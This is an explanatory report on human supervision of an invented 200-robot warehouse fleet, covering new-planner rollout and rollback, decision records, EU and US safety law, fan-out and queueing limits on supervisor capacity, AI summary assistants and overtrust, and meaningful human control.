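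Before restarting a zone, the supervisor has to know that everyone has left. She could have each person who enters take a numbered tag, and keep the zone closed until all the tags are back. Cameras help, but they can miss someone behind a rack. If the operator can't check the danger area and the control system can't prevent a start while someone is in it, the Regulation requires a warning signal that gives people time to get away.

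A full restart should also be gradual. If the invented site starts 20 robots a minute, the last group leaves nine minutes after the first. The average delay is 4.5 minutes, so the fleet completes about 90 fewer jobs, but the supervisor can stop the restart after the first group if the reservations turn out to be wrong.

### Introducing a new decision model

A site that replaces its planner needs evidence that the new one won't cause jams or unsafe work. Little has been published on how commercial fleets make such changes, but software engineers commonly test a new version in stages, each exposing it to more of the real conditions.

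| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Decisions that break an operating limit | How the traffic would have changed |
| Simulation | Jams, late orders and empty batteries | Problems the simulator leaves out |
| Running beside the old system without acting | Slow answers, missing data and strange choices | The effects of its own decisions |
| One floor | Effects on real robots and people | Rare events and the busiest season |

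In the replay, engineers give the new model the orders, positions and battery levels from past days and compare its decisions with the recorded ones. If the model breaks no limit in 30 days of data, they can be 95% confident only that it would do so less than once every ten days, so they still need the check on each decision after the model goes live.

Unlike replay, a simulation can show how one different route would have changed the traffic for every robot that followed. It should include blocked aisles, lost connections and more orders than the site has ever had.

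Next, the new model receives live data and makes decisions, but only the old system's decisions reach the robots. Engineers can review the cases where the two systems' decisions differ most. This stage also tests whether the model decides fast enough. If it takes five seconds to assign a job and a new job arrives every three seconds, it will fall behind.

A company with several floors then uses the new model on one of them. The invented site has only one floor, so it could start with a separate section of 20 robots. Alternating the old and new models from day to day gives a fairer comparison than running one in a quiet week and the other in a busy week. The site should also measure the pickers' pace.

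The managers should decide what would make them go back to the old system before they see any results. They might choose these daily measures:

| Measure | Normal day | Return to the old system at |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stops for people | 40 | 60 |
| Longest wait for an open job | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Deadlocks that need a person | 2 | 6 |
| Most items any picker handles in an hour | 300 | 330 |

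The thresholds have to allow for chance. If safety stops occur independently and normally average 40 a day, the daily count will reach 60 only about once in 500 days, so a count of 60 is a good reason to suspect the new model. Going back to the old software is a handover, like switching to a backup planner. The old software has to be able to read the current map and take over jobs under way, and staff should practise the switch before they need it.

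### Records of a decision

Engineers can reconstruct a decision only if the software recorded what it had to work with at the time. If robot 114 drove into a closed zone, they would need:

- the versions of the software and the map, and the operating limits in force;
- the positions, battery levels, reservations and open orders;
- the options the planner considered, their scores and any random numbers it used;
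- the result of each limit check;
- the command, the time the robot received it and what the robot then did;
- any approval, stop or restart by a person, with the information on her screen.

These records could show whether the planner had the wrong map, the check failed or the supervisor opened the zone. Gill-Lakhowal adds to them how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the motors and who approved the robot's response. Clocks on the robots and the server have to agree, or the records may put events in the wrong order.

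Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If the record of each decision takes up 10 kilobytes, the invented site's 1,200 jobs an hour produce about 105 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its main duties fall on manufacturers. It also treats a group of machines that work together "as an integral whole" as machinery, so a company that combines robots and a fleet manager for its own use may count as the manufacturer of the combined system. Manufacturers must assess the risks from interactions between the machines as well as from each machine.

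The rules on the supervisory function are the most relevant to the invented site. The Regulation defines this function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information and can give limited orders. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start a machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. She must be able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices must be working.

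These rules seem to fit the supervisor's console better than the fleet manager, which gives far more than limited orders. If the draft of ISO 3691-4 uses "supervisory function" in the same way, it would exclude the console.

Where the requirement applies, a machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. A crashed console could stop all 200 robots, so the site would need a spare console. The visibility rule also makes it hard to restart the whole fleet with one button, unless the supervisor can see every area where robots are about to move.

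In addition, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must not cause a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Closed zones and a way to return to the old planner would help a manufacturer meet these requirements. The Regulation also rules out changes to settings that could create a hazard, including changes a machine makes while it learns. As with the draft ISO standard, it is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a trained model that no longer learns.

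The Regulation's record-keeping rules are much narrower than the list above. Manufacturers must make it possible to log interventions and new versions of safety software, and to keep that log for five years. For self-evolving machines, they must also make it possible to store data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. An authority can request these records to check that a machine complies. The records wouldn't include ordinary route choices, so a site that wants to explain its jams has to keep its own.

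Robots that manufacturers put on the EU market before 20 January 2027 under the old directive can remain on sale. A later software update counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain additional protection. A new routing model would often not meet this definition, but it might if, for example, it sent robots through a busy walkway and the site had to add scanners and change the safety controls.

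### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for "high-risk" AI that would have applied directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving the Machinery Regulation to a different list in the AI Act. As a result, only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to machinery.

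The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament and the member states authorise it to make. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, security, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

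The argument for the change is that one product shouldn't have to go through two sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of an autonomous anti-collision device. In principle, its manufacturer will no longer need separate assessments of the AI and the complete machine. The Omnibus also cites the special nature of the machinery sector as a reason.

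The case against the change is that machinery law may not cover the particular ways in which AI fails. One of the Omnibus's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, supports this view. It states that the AI Act deals with risks such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and that it complements product law "without duplicating" it. If so, the two overlapped less than the case for the change implies. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standards, describes the machinery amendment as a late proposal that long remained contentious.

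EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The AI Act's duties for AI in products would also have started on 2 August 2028 under the Omnibus, so the move creates no gap for machinery if the Commission finishes on time. If the Commission is late, machinery will lack requirements that would otherwise have applied automatically. The Commission's list also leaves out the AI Act's duties for companies that use high-risk AI, such as assigning competent people to oversee it and informing workers about it.

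Neither arrangement is likely to apply to most fleet managers. The Omnibus explains that AI intended solely for purposes such as automation or better performance has no safety function. A model that chooses the shortest queue therefore normally has no safety function, unlike a camera model that stops a robot when it detects people. The queue model could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, which is another reason to keep collision protection independent of it.

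The AI Act may also apply to a fleet manager because it treats AI as high-risk if its purpose is to allocate work based on people's individual behaviour or to monitor their performance. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027, and the machinery change doesn't affect them. Software that sends shelves to the shortest queue may not count as high-risk on this ground, even if the fastest picker ends up with the most work, because its purpose is to avoid queues.

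### General duties in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, and OSHA has no specific standard for robots. Instead, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA also has binding rules on related matters, such as isolating a machine's power before somebody repairs it.

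EU and US law differ mainly in when they apply and to whom. The EU requires a manufacturer to show that a machine is safe before selling it, and has separate duties for employers. The US general duty clause applies only to employers, and OSHA usually enforces it through inspections, often after a complaint or injury. To prove a violation, OSHA has to show that the hazard was recognised and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. OSHA used the clause in the ergonomics case that Amazon settled in December 2024.

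Voluntary standards such as R15.08 supply much of the detail. OSHA can't penalise a company simply for ignoring one, but it can use the standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that standards aren't law, but that companies have little choice once customers or regulators require certification. Requiring certification works best for large buyers who can refuse a robot that doesn't comply.

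The US approach lets a site change its planner without waiting for new legislation. But a buyer there can't rely on the law to set a minimum for what the supervisor can see before a restart, or for how long the software keeps its safety records, so the purchase contract has to specify both.

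## How many robots one person can supervise

The supervisor at the invented site watches 200 robots but can help only one at a time. How many she can look after depends mainly on how long a robot works well on its own (the neglect time) and how long each intervention takes her (the interaction time). Researchers use these two times to calculate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise without the robots' performance falling.

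### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the observation that a robot usually becomes less effective the longer a person ignores it. Its neglect time ends when its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum. The interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again, including the time to work out what is wrong. The formula is:

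fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The extra 1 is the robot that the person is helping while the others work.

Suppose each robot at the invented site needs 2 minutes of help once every 8 hours. Its neglect time is 480 minutes, so the formula gives a limit of 480 ÷ 2 + 1 = 241 robots. In theory, the site could add 41 robots without hiring anyone.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to run into trouble, so people can ignore it for longer. If the invented site halved its robots' speed, the formula might allow twice as many robots, but the larger fleet would deliver no more than before.

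The formula also assumes that a supervisor with 241 robots is busy every minute of the shift, and that each robot needs help just as she finishes with the previous one.

### Requests that arrive at random

Real requests bunch together, so robots have to wait even when the supervisor could handle the average load. The simplest model of this is a queue with one server, in which requests arrive at random and take varying lengths of time:

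average wait = s × b ÷ (1 − b)

Here s is the average interaction time and b is the share of her time that requests take up. With 200 robots, she receives 25 requests an hour, which together take 50 minutes, so b is five-sixths and the average wait is 10 minutes.

| Robots | Share of her time taken up | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 1.4 minutes |
| 150 | 63% | 3.3 minutes |
| 200 | 83% | 10 minutes |
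| 220 | 92% | 22 minutes |
| 240 | 100% | No limit |

Increasing the fleet from 200 robots to 220 more than doubles the wait for help. About ten robots would be waiting at any moment instead of about four, so adding 20 robots would give the site only about 14 more in use.

These estimated waits are somewhat too high, because the model assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. If a waiting robot can't send another request, the average wait is about 8 minutes for 200 robots and 13 minutes for 220, so it still grows much faster than the fleet.

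Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put waiting into the fan-out formula itself:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot's waiting time includes the time it spends in a queue while the operator helps another robot, and the time it spends in trouble before the operator notices. If robots at the invented site waited 2 minutes on average, their fan-out would fall from 241 to 121. With a 10-minute wait, it would fall to 41.

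This correction is probably too strict for a warehouse. It counts a robot's time in the queue as the supervisor's time, although she is helping another robot while this one waits. In the queue model, she can look after 200 robots with a 10-minute wait, as long as the site can accept the delay. Cummings and Mitchell were writing about unmanned aircraft (UAVs), where a 10-minute wait could cause the mission to fail or the vehicle to be lost.

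### When one aisle stops 20 robots

Suppose a fallen pallet or a deadlock blocks an aisle, and 20 robots request help at once. If the supervisor is free, she can start on the first immediately, but the last waits 38 minutes while she deals with the other 19.

Help requests keep coming in from other robots in the meantime. The 20 requests add 40 minutes of work, but she has only about 10 spare minutes an hour. In the simple queue model, she catches up in about four hours on average, which is half the shift.

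The formula failed because it assumes that robots get into trouble independently of one another, an assumption Crandall and Cummings (2007) state in their work on teams of robots. The blocked aisle causes a delay because the requests arrive together. It raises the number of requests over the whole shift only from 200 to 220, which would barely change the average.

The older models also wrongly assume that each intervention helps only one robot, a limitation that Perkins (2025) criticises in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*. If a pallet is blocking 20 robots, moving it may allow all of them to drive on. The supervisor faces 38 minutes of queueing only if her screen presents the obstruction as 20 separate problems.

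### Experiments with simulated vehicles

The early experiments found much lower fan-outs than 241. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people search a simulated maze for 10 hidden targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could keep busy, and the researchers measured the average number moving. The experiment used three kinds of robot. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off and kept trying, and the third planned a way around obstacles within sensor range.

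Eight people at a time raced one another for cash prizes, which the researchers had added because some paid volunteers in the first trials hadn't made much effort. The table shows the average fan-out.

| Robot | Dense obstacles (35%) | Fewer obstacles (22%) | Dense obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way around | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

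The better robots had longer periods of useful activity, and fan-out rose roughly in proportion, as the theory predicts. On the low-resolution screen, people had to scroll to see the whole maze, and each interaction took 25% to 46% more effort (last column). A warehouse might therefore raise fan-out more cheaply by improving the supervisor's screen than by improving the robots.

Olsen and Wood also tried to measure neglect time in advance by letting robots run until they got stuck. The resulting figures were too high because people often stepped in earlier, when they could see a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot to cope. The simulated robots never crashed, so people would probably trust real ones even less.

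*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person believes it can. In the study, this model was more accurate than the two most common fan-out models, which both overestimated the number of robots people could handle. Goodrich, who helped devise the original fan-out formula, is a co-author.

Each robot at the invented site can run for 8 hours without attention. If the supervisor believed that a robot needed attention every 2 hours, and spent 2 minutes on each check, she could look after only 61 robots. If she believed that it could run for 12 hours, a robot that failed without raising an alarm could stand idle for 4 hours.

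Cummings and Mitchell based their estimates on a simulated military mission in which each operator supervised four unmanned aircraft. Accounting for waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. Even with the highest level of automation, where the software acted by itself and the operator handled exceptions, the cut was 36%. A 67% cut would reduce the invented site's 241 robots to about 80, and a 36% cut would reduce them to about 154, though nobody has shown that these percentages apply to warehouses.

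### One person and a swarm of 100

The largest number comes from a military exercise. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied two people who commanded a swarm of drones and ground vehicles in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021, during trials organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

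The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the swarm on a model of the town, and chose tactics such as surveying a building. Software could then select suitable vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

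Sensors recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software turned the readings into an estimate of workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, about 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the overload threshold. The commanders still completed their missions.

The most stressful shift also had the most overload. On a day with important visitors, the plan was to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once, and many blocked one another. A commander would normally wait for the vehicles to resolve this themselves, but this one stepped in early to get the swarm moving. During the 35 minutes that the visitors watched, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest spell of overload lasted just over three and a half minutes. The audience may have caused some of the effect, since stress also raises the heart rate.

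Several details make the result less general than its title suggests:

- On the main test days, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles. The rest, between 30 and 125, were simulated.
- Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had worked on the project for about four years.
- Other people changed the batteries, watched for danger in the field and looked after the dispatching software.
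- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the workload came from a model instead of a measurement.

The study also focused on the commander's workload. A warehouse manager would want to know how long each stuck vehicle waited for help, since a commander with a comfortable workload could still leave some waiting.

### From the exercise to the warehouse

The absolute numbers from these experiments don't apply to warehouses. People handled up to nine robots in a maze and about 100 in a mock town, a difference due largely to how much help the robots needed and what kinds of command they accepted. Warehouse robots work on a mapped floor and repeat the same few jobs, so they should need less attention than drones in an unfamiliar town.

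Other differences make supervising warehouse robots harder. A shift at Fort Campbell lasted between 1 and 3.5 hours, while a warehouse supervisor may work 8 hours a day all year. She probably didn't build the software. People may be walking among her robots, and she may have to deal with a lorry driver or a missing picker at the same time.

The pattern of these results is more likely to apply to industrial robots than the numbers are. In all of the experiments, people were limited by how often the vehicles needed their attention and how easily they could tell when. The swarm commander's workload also rose when many vehicles got in one another's way, as happens in a blocked aisle.

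No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how many robots a warehouse or factory supervisor can handle. *Mastering a robot workforce* (2025), a review in the journal *Ergonomics*, found 658 records on people who supervise several robots, analysed 44 studies in detail, and turned them into a checklist for designing such jobs. *How many Robots is too many?*, a related review, calls information on these systems scarce and recommends research in unstudied industries.

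Field tests of warehouse robots usually measure how the robots perform. In Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues' *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026), an operator gave each of four robots a destination and software did the rest. The researchers reported mission times and conflicts between robots, and kept everyone else out of the test area. A ratio of one person to four robots in such a test does not show how many robots that person could manage at most.

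### Why watching is hard

A supervisor can fail when she has too much or too little to do. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) treat it as well established that supervising more robots reduces a person's attention and raises her workload. Cummings and Mitchell add that people also lose track of a situation when little is happening, because they become bored and complacent.

More reliable robots can therefore relieve an overloaded supervisor but leave her with too little to do. If each robot at the invented site needed help only once in 80 hours, the supervisor would get 2.5 requests an hour and would be busy 8% of the time. The formula would give a limit of 2,401 robots. But she would spend most of the shift watching a screen on which nothing went wrong, and she might be slow to react when something did.

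In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation, which people do badly.

Watching matters most for failures that don't raise an alarm, such as a livelock, in which robots keep moving but finish nothing. The supervisor needs almost 17 minutes to look at each of the 200 robots for five seconds. She has only 10 spare minutes an hour, so one round takes 100 minutes. Software that flags any robot which hasn't finished a job in the past 20 minutes would find most of these failures sooner.

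Trust also affects how closely a supervisor checks the robots' decisions. Someone who has seen a fleet manager make a thousand good decisions has a sensible reason to check the next one less carefully. This becomes overtrust when she stops checking in conditions the software has never handled, such as the first day of a new layout. Too little trust can lead to unnecessary interruptions, as when Olsen and Wood's volunteers interrupted robots that could have continued alone.

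Bainbridge was also concerned about the loss of skill. People forget how to do a job by hand if they never do it, and with automation they take over only when something unusual has happened. A supervisor who has gone months without practice then needs more skill than ordinary manual work requires. New supervisors may be worse off, because they may never have run the floor without the software.

### A yardstick from process plants

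Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with crowded alarm screens for decades. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, publishes widely used guidance on how many alarms one operator can handle. It rates an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes as very likely to be acceptable, one every 5 minutes as manageable, and one every 2 minutes as likely to be too demanding. An operator should be able to manage up to 10 alarms in the 10 minutes after a major upset, but would find it hard to cope with more than 20.

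The supervisor at the invented site gets a request every 2.4 minutes, close to the rate that EEMUA considers too demanding. The blocked aisle adds 20 more requests within moments. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

| Limit | Robots allowed at the invented site |
|---|---|
| Fan-out formula | 241 |
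| Supervisor busy no more than 70% of the time | 168 |
| One request every 5 minutes | 96 |
| One request every 10 minutes | 48 |

The plant figures may be too cautious for robots. A refinery alarm can require an operator to diagnose a whole chemical process, while a robot may only need permission to reverse. But the invented site's 25 requests an hour don't include low-battery warnings, late orders or phone calls. If a site's alarm rate is well above the plant guidance, its managers should check how long requests wait and how many the supervisor misses before adding more robots.

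### Grouping and ranking requests

Grouping requests by cause helps most when an aisle is blocked. Instead of 20 alarms, the supervisor sees one, with the location of the obstruction and a list of the robots behind it. Sending somebody to move the pallet and confirm that the aisle is clear might take her five minutes, compared with 40 for handling the alarms separately.

The software can only estimate which requests share a cause. A simple rule might group all requests from the same part of the floor within two minutes. If that part produces a tenth of all ordinary requests, about one group in twelve will include a robot with an unrelated fault, such as a shifted load. The screen should therefore still show each robot's fault code, and any robot that doesn't move when the aisle clears should get a separate alarm again.

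Ranking requests by their consequences shortens the wait for the most serious ones. A robot blocking a fire exit should come before one that is late with a delivery, even if the late robot asked first. Suppose a tenth of the requests at the invented site are urgent, and the supervisor always takes those next. In the queue model, the average wait for urgent requests falls from 10 minutes to less than 2, while the average for the others rises only to about 11.

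The software must rank requests for help by how each problem affects the whole floor. A robot with a trivial sensor fault may be blocking the only lift, with 15 others behind it, while a robot with a dead motor may be parked harmlessly in a bay. Ranking by the severity of the fault would wrongly put the dead motor first. Low-ranked requests also need to move up the longer they wait, as orders do, or some might never reach the supervisor.

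### More people and more practice

Adding a second supervisor reduces each person's ordinary load of 50 minutes an hour, which grouping and ranking do not. If two people shared one queue of requests from the 200 robots, the average wait would fall from 10 minutes to about 25 seconds. If a second person costs too much, two similar sites could share their supervisors. In the queue model, the average wait would be 4.5 minutes if two people jointly served 400 robots, less than half the wait if each served 200 separately.

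*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* compares sharing robots among operators to a call centre, where anyone free takes the next request, and contrasts it with giving each operator a fixed group of robots. With sharing, the person who answers may not know what has just happened around the robot, so she may need longer to understand each problem, which uses up some of the time saved. The paper also proposes separate roles for commanding the whole team, helping single robots and coordinating robots that depend on one another. A blocked aisle is a job for a coordinator, because someone busy with single robots may not see it as one problem.

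Practicing manual recovery helps supervisors keep the skill. A site that runs around the clock with one supervisor per shift needs about five supervisors to cover the week. If the whole fleet stops twice a year, each supervisor will handle a full restart about once every two and a half years, which is too rare to stay good at it without practice.

Supervisors at the invented site could practise in a simulator every few months and run real exercises on a small part of the floor during a quiet hour. In a useful exercise, the supervisor would find the cause of a jam with the grouping software switched off, direct robots out of a lane one at a time, and restart a zone from the robots' actual positions. Timing these exercises would also show whether the assumed two minutes per request is realistic.

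### Assistants for supervisors

Companies have begun to offer AI assistants that summarise what is happening on the floor. In October 2025, Amazon announced one for its warehouse managers, called Project Eluna. According to the company, it combines past and current data about a building, predicts bottlenecks and recommends responses, such as moving workers from one area to another. Managers can ask it questions in ordinary language instead of searching through many screens. The company planned to try it first at a site in Tennessee. Amazon doesn't seem to have published how often the recommendations are right or whether managers make better decisions with them.

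In June 2026 Amazon showed a new version of its mobile robot Proteus that takes conversational instructions. Texas Guardian's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands* reports that the existing model works at 25 sites in the United States and only moves carts around the loading docks. The new version will be able to travel throughout the warehouse, and Amazon expects to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, said people will only have to give the robot a job, and it will decide how urgent the job is, which way to go and when.

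A robot like this could shorten the interaction time, because telling it to take a cart to dock 4 is quicker than finding the right menu. It could also let workers solve small problems without calling the supervisor. But if ten people on the floor can each give robots new jobs, she may no longer know why the robots are doing what they're doing, and two people might give conflicting instructions. In Dresser's description, the robot also works out the priority itself, so a site that requires approval for priority changes would have to apply the same rule to spoken requests. The supervisor's screen should show who asked for what and how the robot interpreted it.

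### When the summary is wrong

An assistant that makes mistakes can still save time, provided that the supervisor catches them. Suppose a request takes her 2 minutes on average without the assistant, 1 minute when it explains the problem correctly, and 10 minutes when its explanation is wrong. If 5% of its explanations are wrong, the average request takes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 minutes, and she is busy 60% of the time instead of 83%. If more than about 11% were wrong, she would spend less time on requests without the assistant.

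This arithmetic covers only the mistakes she notices. Suppose the assistant reports that a pallet has blocked aisle 7 and that 20 robots are waiting behind it. Only 19 of them are waiting for the pallet; the first one stopped because a worker fell in front of it. If she waits for a convenient time to send someone with a pallet truck, the worker may lie there for half an hour. The robot's scanner worked, and the data included the fault code for a safety stop, but the assistant left the code out of its summary.

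A summary that names the wrong place can also cause damage. If the supervisor closes aisle 8 instead of aisle 7, the fleet manager reroutes robots away from a clear aisle and keeps sending them into the blocked one. Khalid and Min's simulations showed how one false report can change the routes of robots that were never near the reported location. A false summary that a supervisor has confirmed could be harder to correct than an unconfirmed report, because the software may treat it as a person's decision.

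A supervisor who relies on an assistant's summaries is likely to miss more mistakes as the assistant improves. She will check every summary if one in three is wrong, but checking seems a waste of time if only one in a hundred is wrong, especially when 20 robots are waiting. A fluent explanation can also seem more certain than the data behind it, which may be incomplete or several minutes old.

The site can design the screen so that the supervisor can check each of the assistant's summaries in seconds, for example by showing it beside a camera image, the original fault codes and the time of the latest data. Safety stops and emergency calls should go directly to the supervisor, without passing through the assistant. The assistant should not be able to close a request or restart a robot, so that a mistake in its text can't move a machine unless a person acts on it. If the assistant stops working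 altogether, the supervisor still needs the plain list of alarms and enough practice to work from it.

Managers can measure overtrust by adding wrong summaries to practice sessions. At the invented site, an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time would make about 10 mistakes in a shift of 200 requests. If the supervisor accepted 5 of 20 planted errors in practice, she would probably let two or three real ones through every shift. The managers could then decide which kinds of request the assistant shouldn't summarise.

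## What makes human control meaningful

"Oversight" can mean several kinds of authority, and a site can have one without the others. For example, the invented site could hire enough supervisors to answer every request for help within a minute, but those supervisors could still have no say in which orders the fleet prioritises or how fast it sends shelves to the pickers.

### Four things called oversight

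- **Seeing** is knowing what the fleet is doing and why.
- **Intervening** is changing what it does in time to matter, for example by closing an aisle.
- **Setting the aim** is deciding what the fleet should achieve and what it may not do along the way.
- **Answering for the result** is owing other people an explanation, and taking the blame if the explanation isn't good enough.

A camera lets someone see a jam but not clear it. A picker with an emergency-stop button can stop the robot without knowing where it was going. If the site never changed the software's default weights, the vendor may have set the robot's goals without anyone noticing.

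A person is "in the loop" if the software waits for her approval before it acts. She is "on the loop" if the software acts by itself while she watches and can step in. Both terms describe how she can intervene, but not whether she understands what she is approving. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) mentions a newer term, "over the loop", for people with power over a system's goals and constraints. Of the three terms, this one is closest to setting the aim, but none covers answering for the result.

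Engineers also rank systems by how much the software does alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, use ten levels. At the lowest, the computer gives no help, and at the highest it makes every decision without human input. In between are software that acts only with approval, which puts a person in the loop, and software that gives her a limited time to object, which puts her on it. The level can differ between four stages of the work:

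| Stage | At the invented site | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Robots report their positions and battery levels | High |
| Analysing it | Software groups 20 alarms, and the supervisor judges the cause | Medium |
| Choosing an action | The fleet manager picks jobs and routes, and the supervisor approves priority changes | High, with exceptions |
| Carrying it out | Robots drive, and a person moves the fallen pallet | High, with exceptions |

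Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by its effect on people's workload, awareness, complacency and skills. Their levels of automation are useful for that, but they don't measure control. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) consider a single scale inadequate, partly because it ignores context. For example, two fleets could be at the same level even though one pursues an objective its manager chose and reviews, while the other runs on default settings nobody at the site has read.

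### Tracking: does the fleet respond to human reasons?

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give it two conditions, tracking and tracing, which they also apply to civilian machines such as self-driving cars. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person may lack the information, options or mental capacity to do more than press a button when a light comes on.

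Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In this theory, a person has the control needed for responsibility if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines and software as part of the process through which people act.

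Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For a reason R and a fitting response X, this means roughly:

- if R held, the fleet would do X;
- if R did not hold, the fleet would not do X.

These conditions include situations that haven't happened yet, so a good record doesn't prove that a system meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well until researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. A robot fleet could fail in the same way. Suppose people usually work in aisle 7 in the afternoon, and a trained model keeps robots out during those hours. The model may have learned only that aisle 7 is slow in the afternoon. If so, it will send robots in when a mechanic works there one quiet morning, even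 after a hundred afternoons without an error.

A fleet can also respond well to the reasons close to a single action but badly to the broader plans and values behind it, a distinction Baum and colleagues use. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but still fail to account for its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A fleet manager may correctly identify the station with the shortest queue but fail to account for the site's commitment not to overload any picker.

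Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful control while it pursues a bad goal. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to clear up an ambiguity in their account. According to Baum and colleagues, he argues that a system has to respond to considerations that actually count for or against an action, not just to whatever moves the person in charge. Suppose a manager cares only about her delivery bonus, and the fleet follows her wishes exactly while it wears out the pickers. If only her motives count, the fleet responds to the right reasons. On Veluwenkamp's view it doesn't, because the pickers' health is a reason whether she cares about it or not. A site therefore can't settle by technical tests alone whether its fleet tracks the right reasons, because it first has to decide which reasons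 those are.

### Tracing: does anyone understand it and accept responsibility?

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person needs both kinds of understanding. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that their ranking model has no information about deadlines, but consider its use the customer's responsibility. The site's manager accepts responsibility for late orders, but believes that urgent orders go first. Nobody meets the condition, even though everyone is acting in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

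Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to react at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who bought a fleet of robots without checking whether anyone could close an aisle quickly may be responsible when nobody can do so months later.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that make the two conditions more practical. The system needs explicit moral boundaries on where and when it may operate. People and software need compatible pictures of the situation. A person's responsibility has to match her ability and authority. The software's actions need explicit links to the actions of people who know they are responsible. The table lists checks for the invented site based on these properties.

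| What the check covers | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a fact | Simulate a mechanic in an aisle that is usually empty | Robots drive in as usual |
| Response to the aim | Give late orders more weight | Old orders wait as long as before |
| Moral boundaries | List the situations in which the fleet may not run by itself | Nobody has a list, or the software can't detect one of the situations |
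| Compatible pictures | Compare the supervisor's screen with the planner's map | They disagree about a closed aisle |
| Understanding | Ask the manager to predict the fleet's response to 20 simulated events | She does no better than someone guessing |
| Ability and authority | For each of the supervisor's duties, find the information, control and time she has for it | One of them is missing |
| A link to a person | Take a rule the fleet followed yesterday and ask who approved it | Nobody knows |

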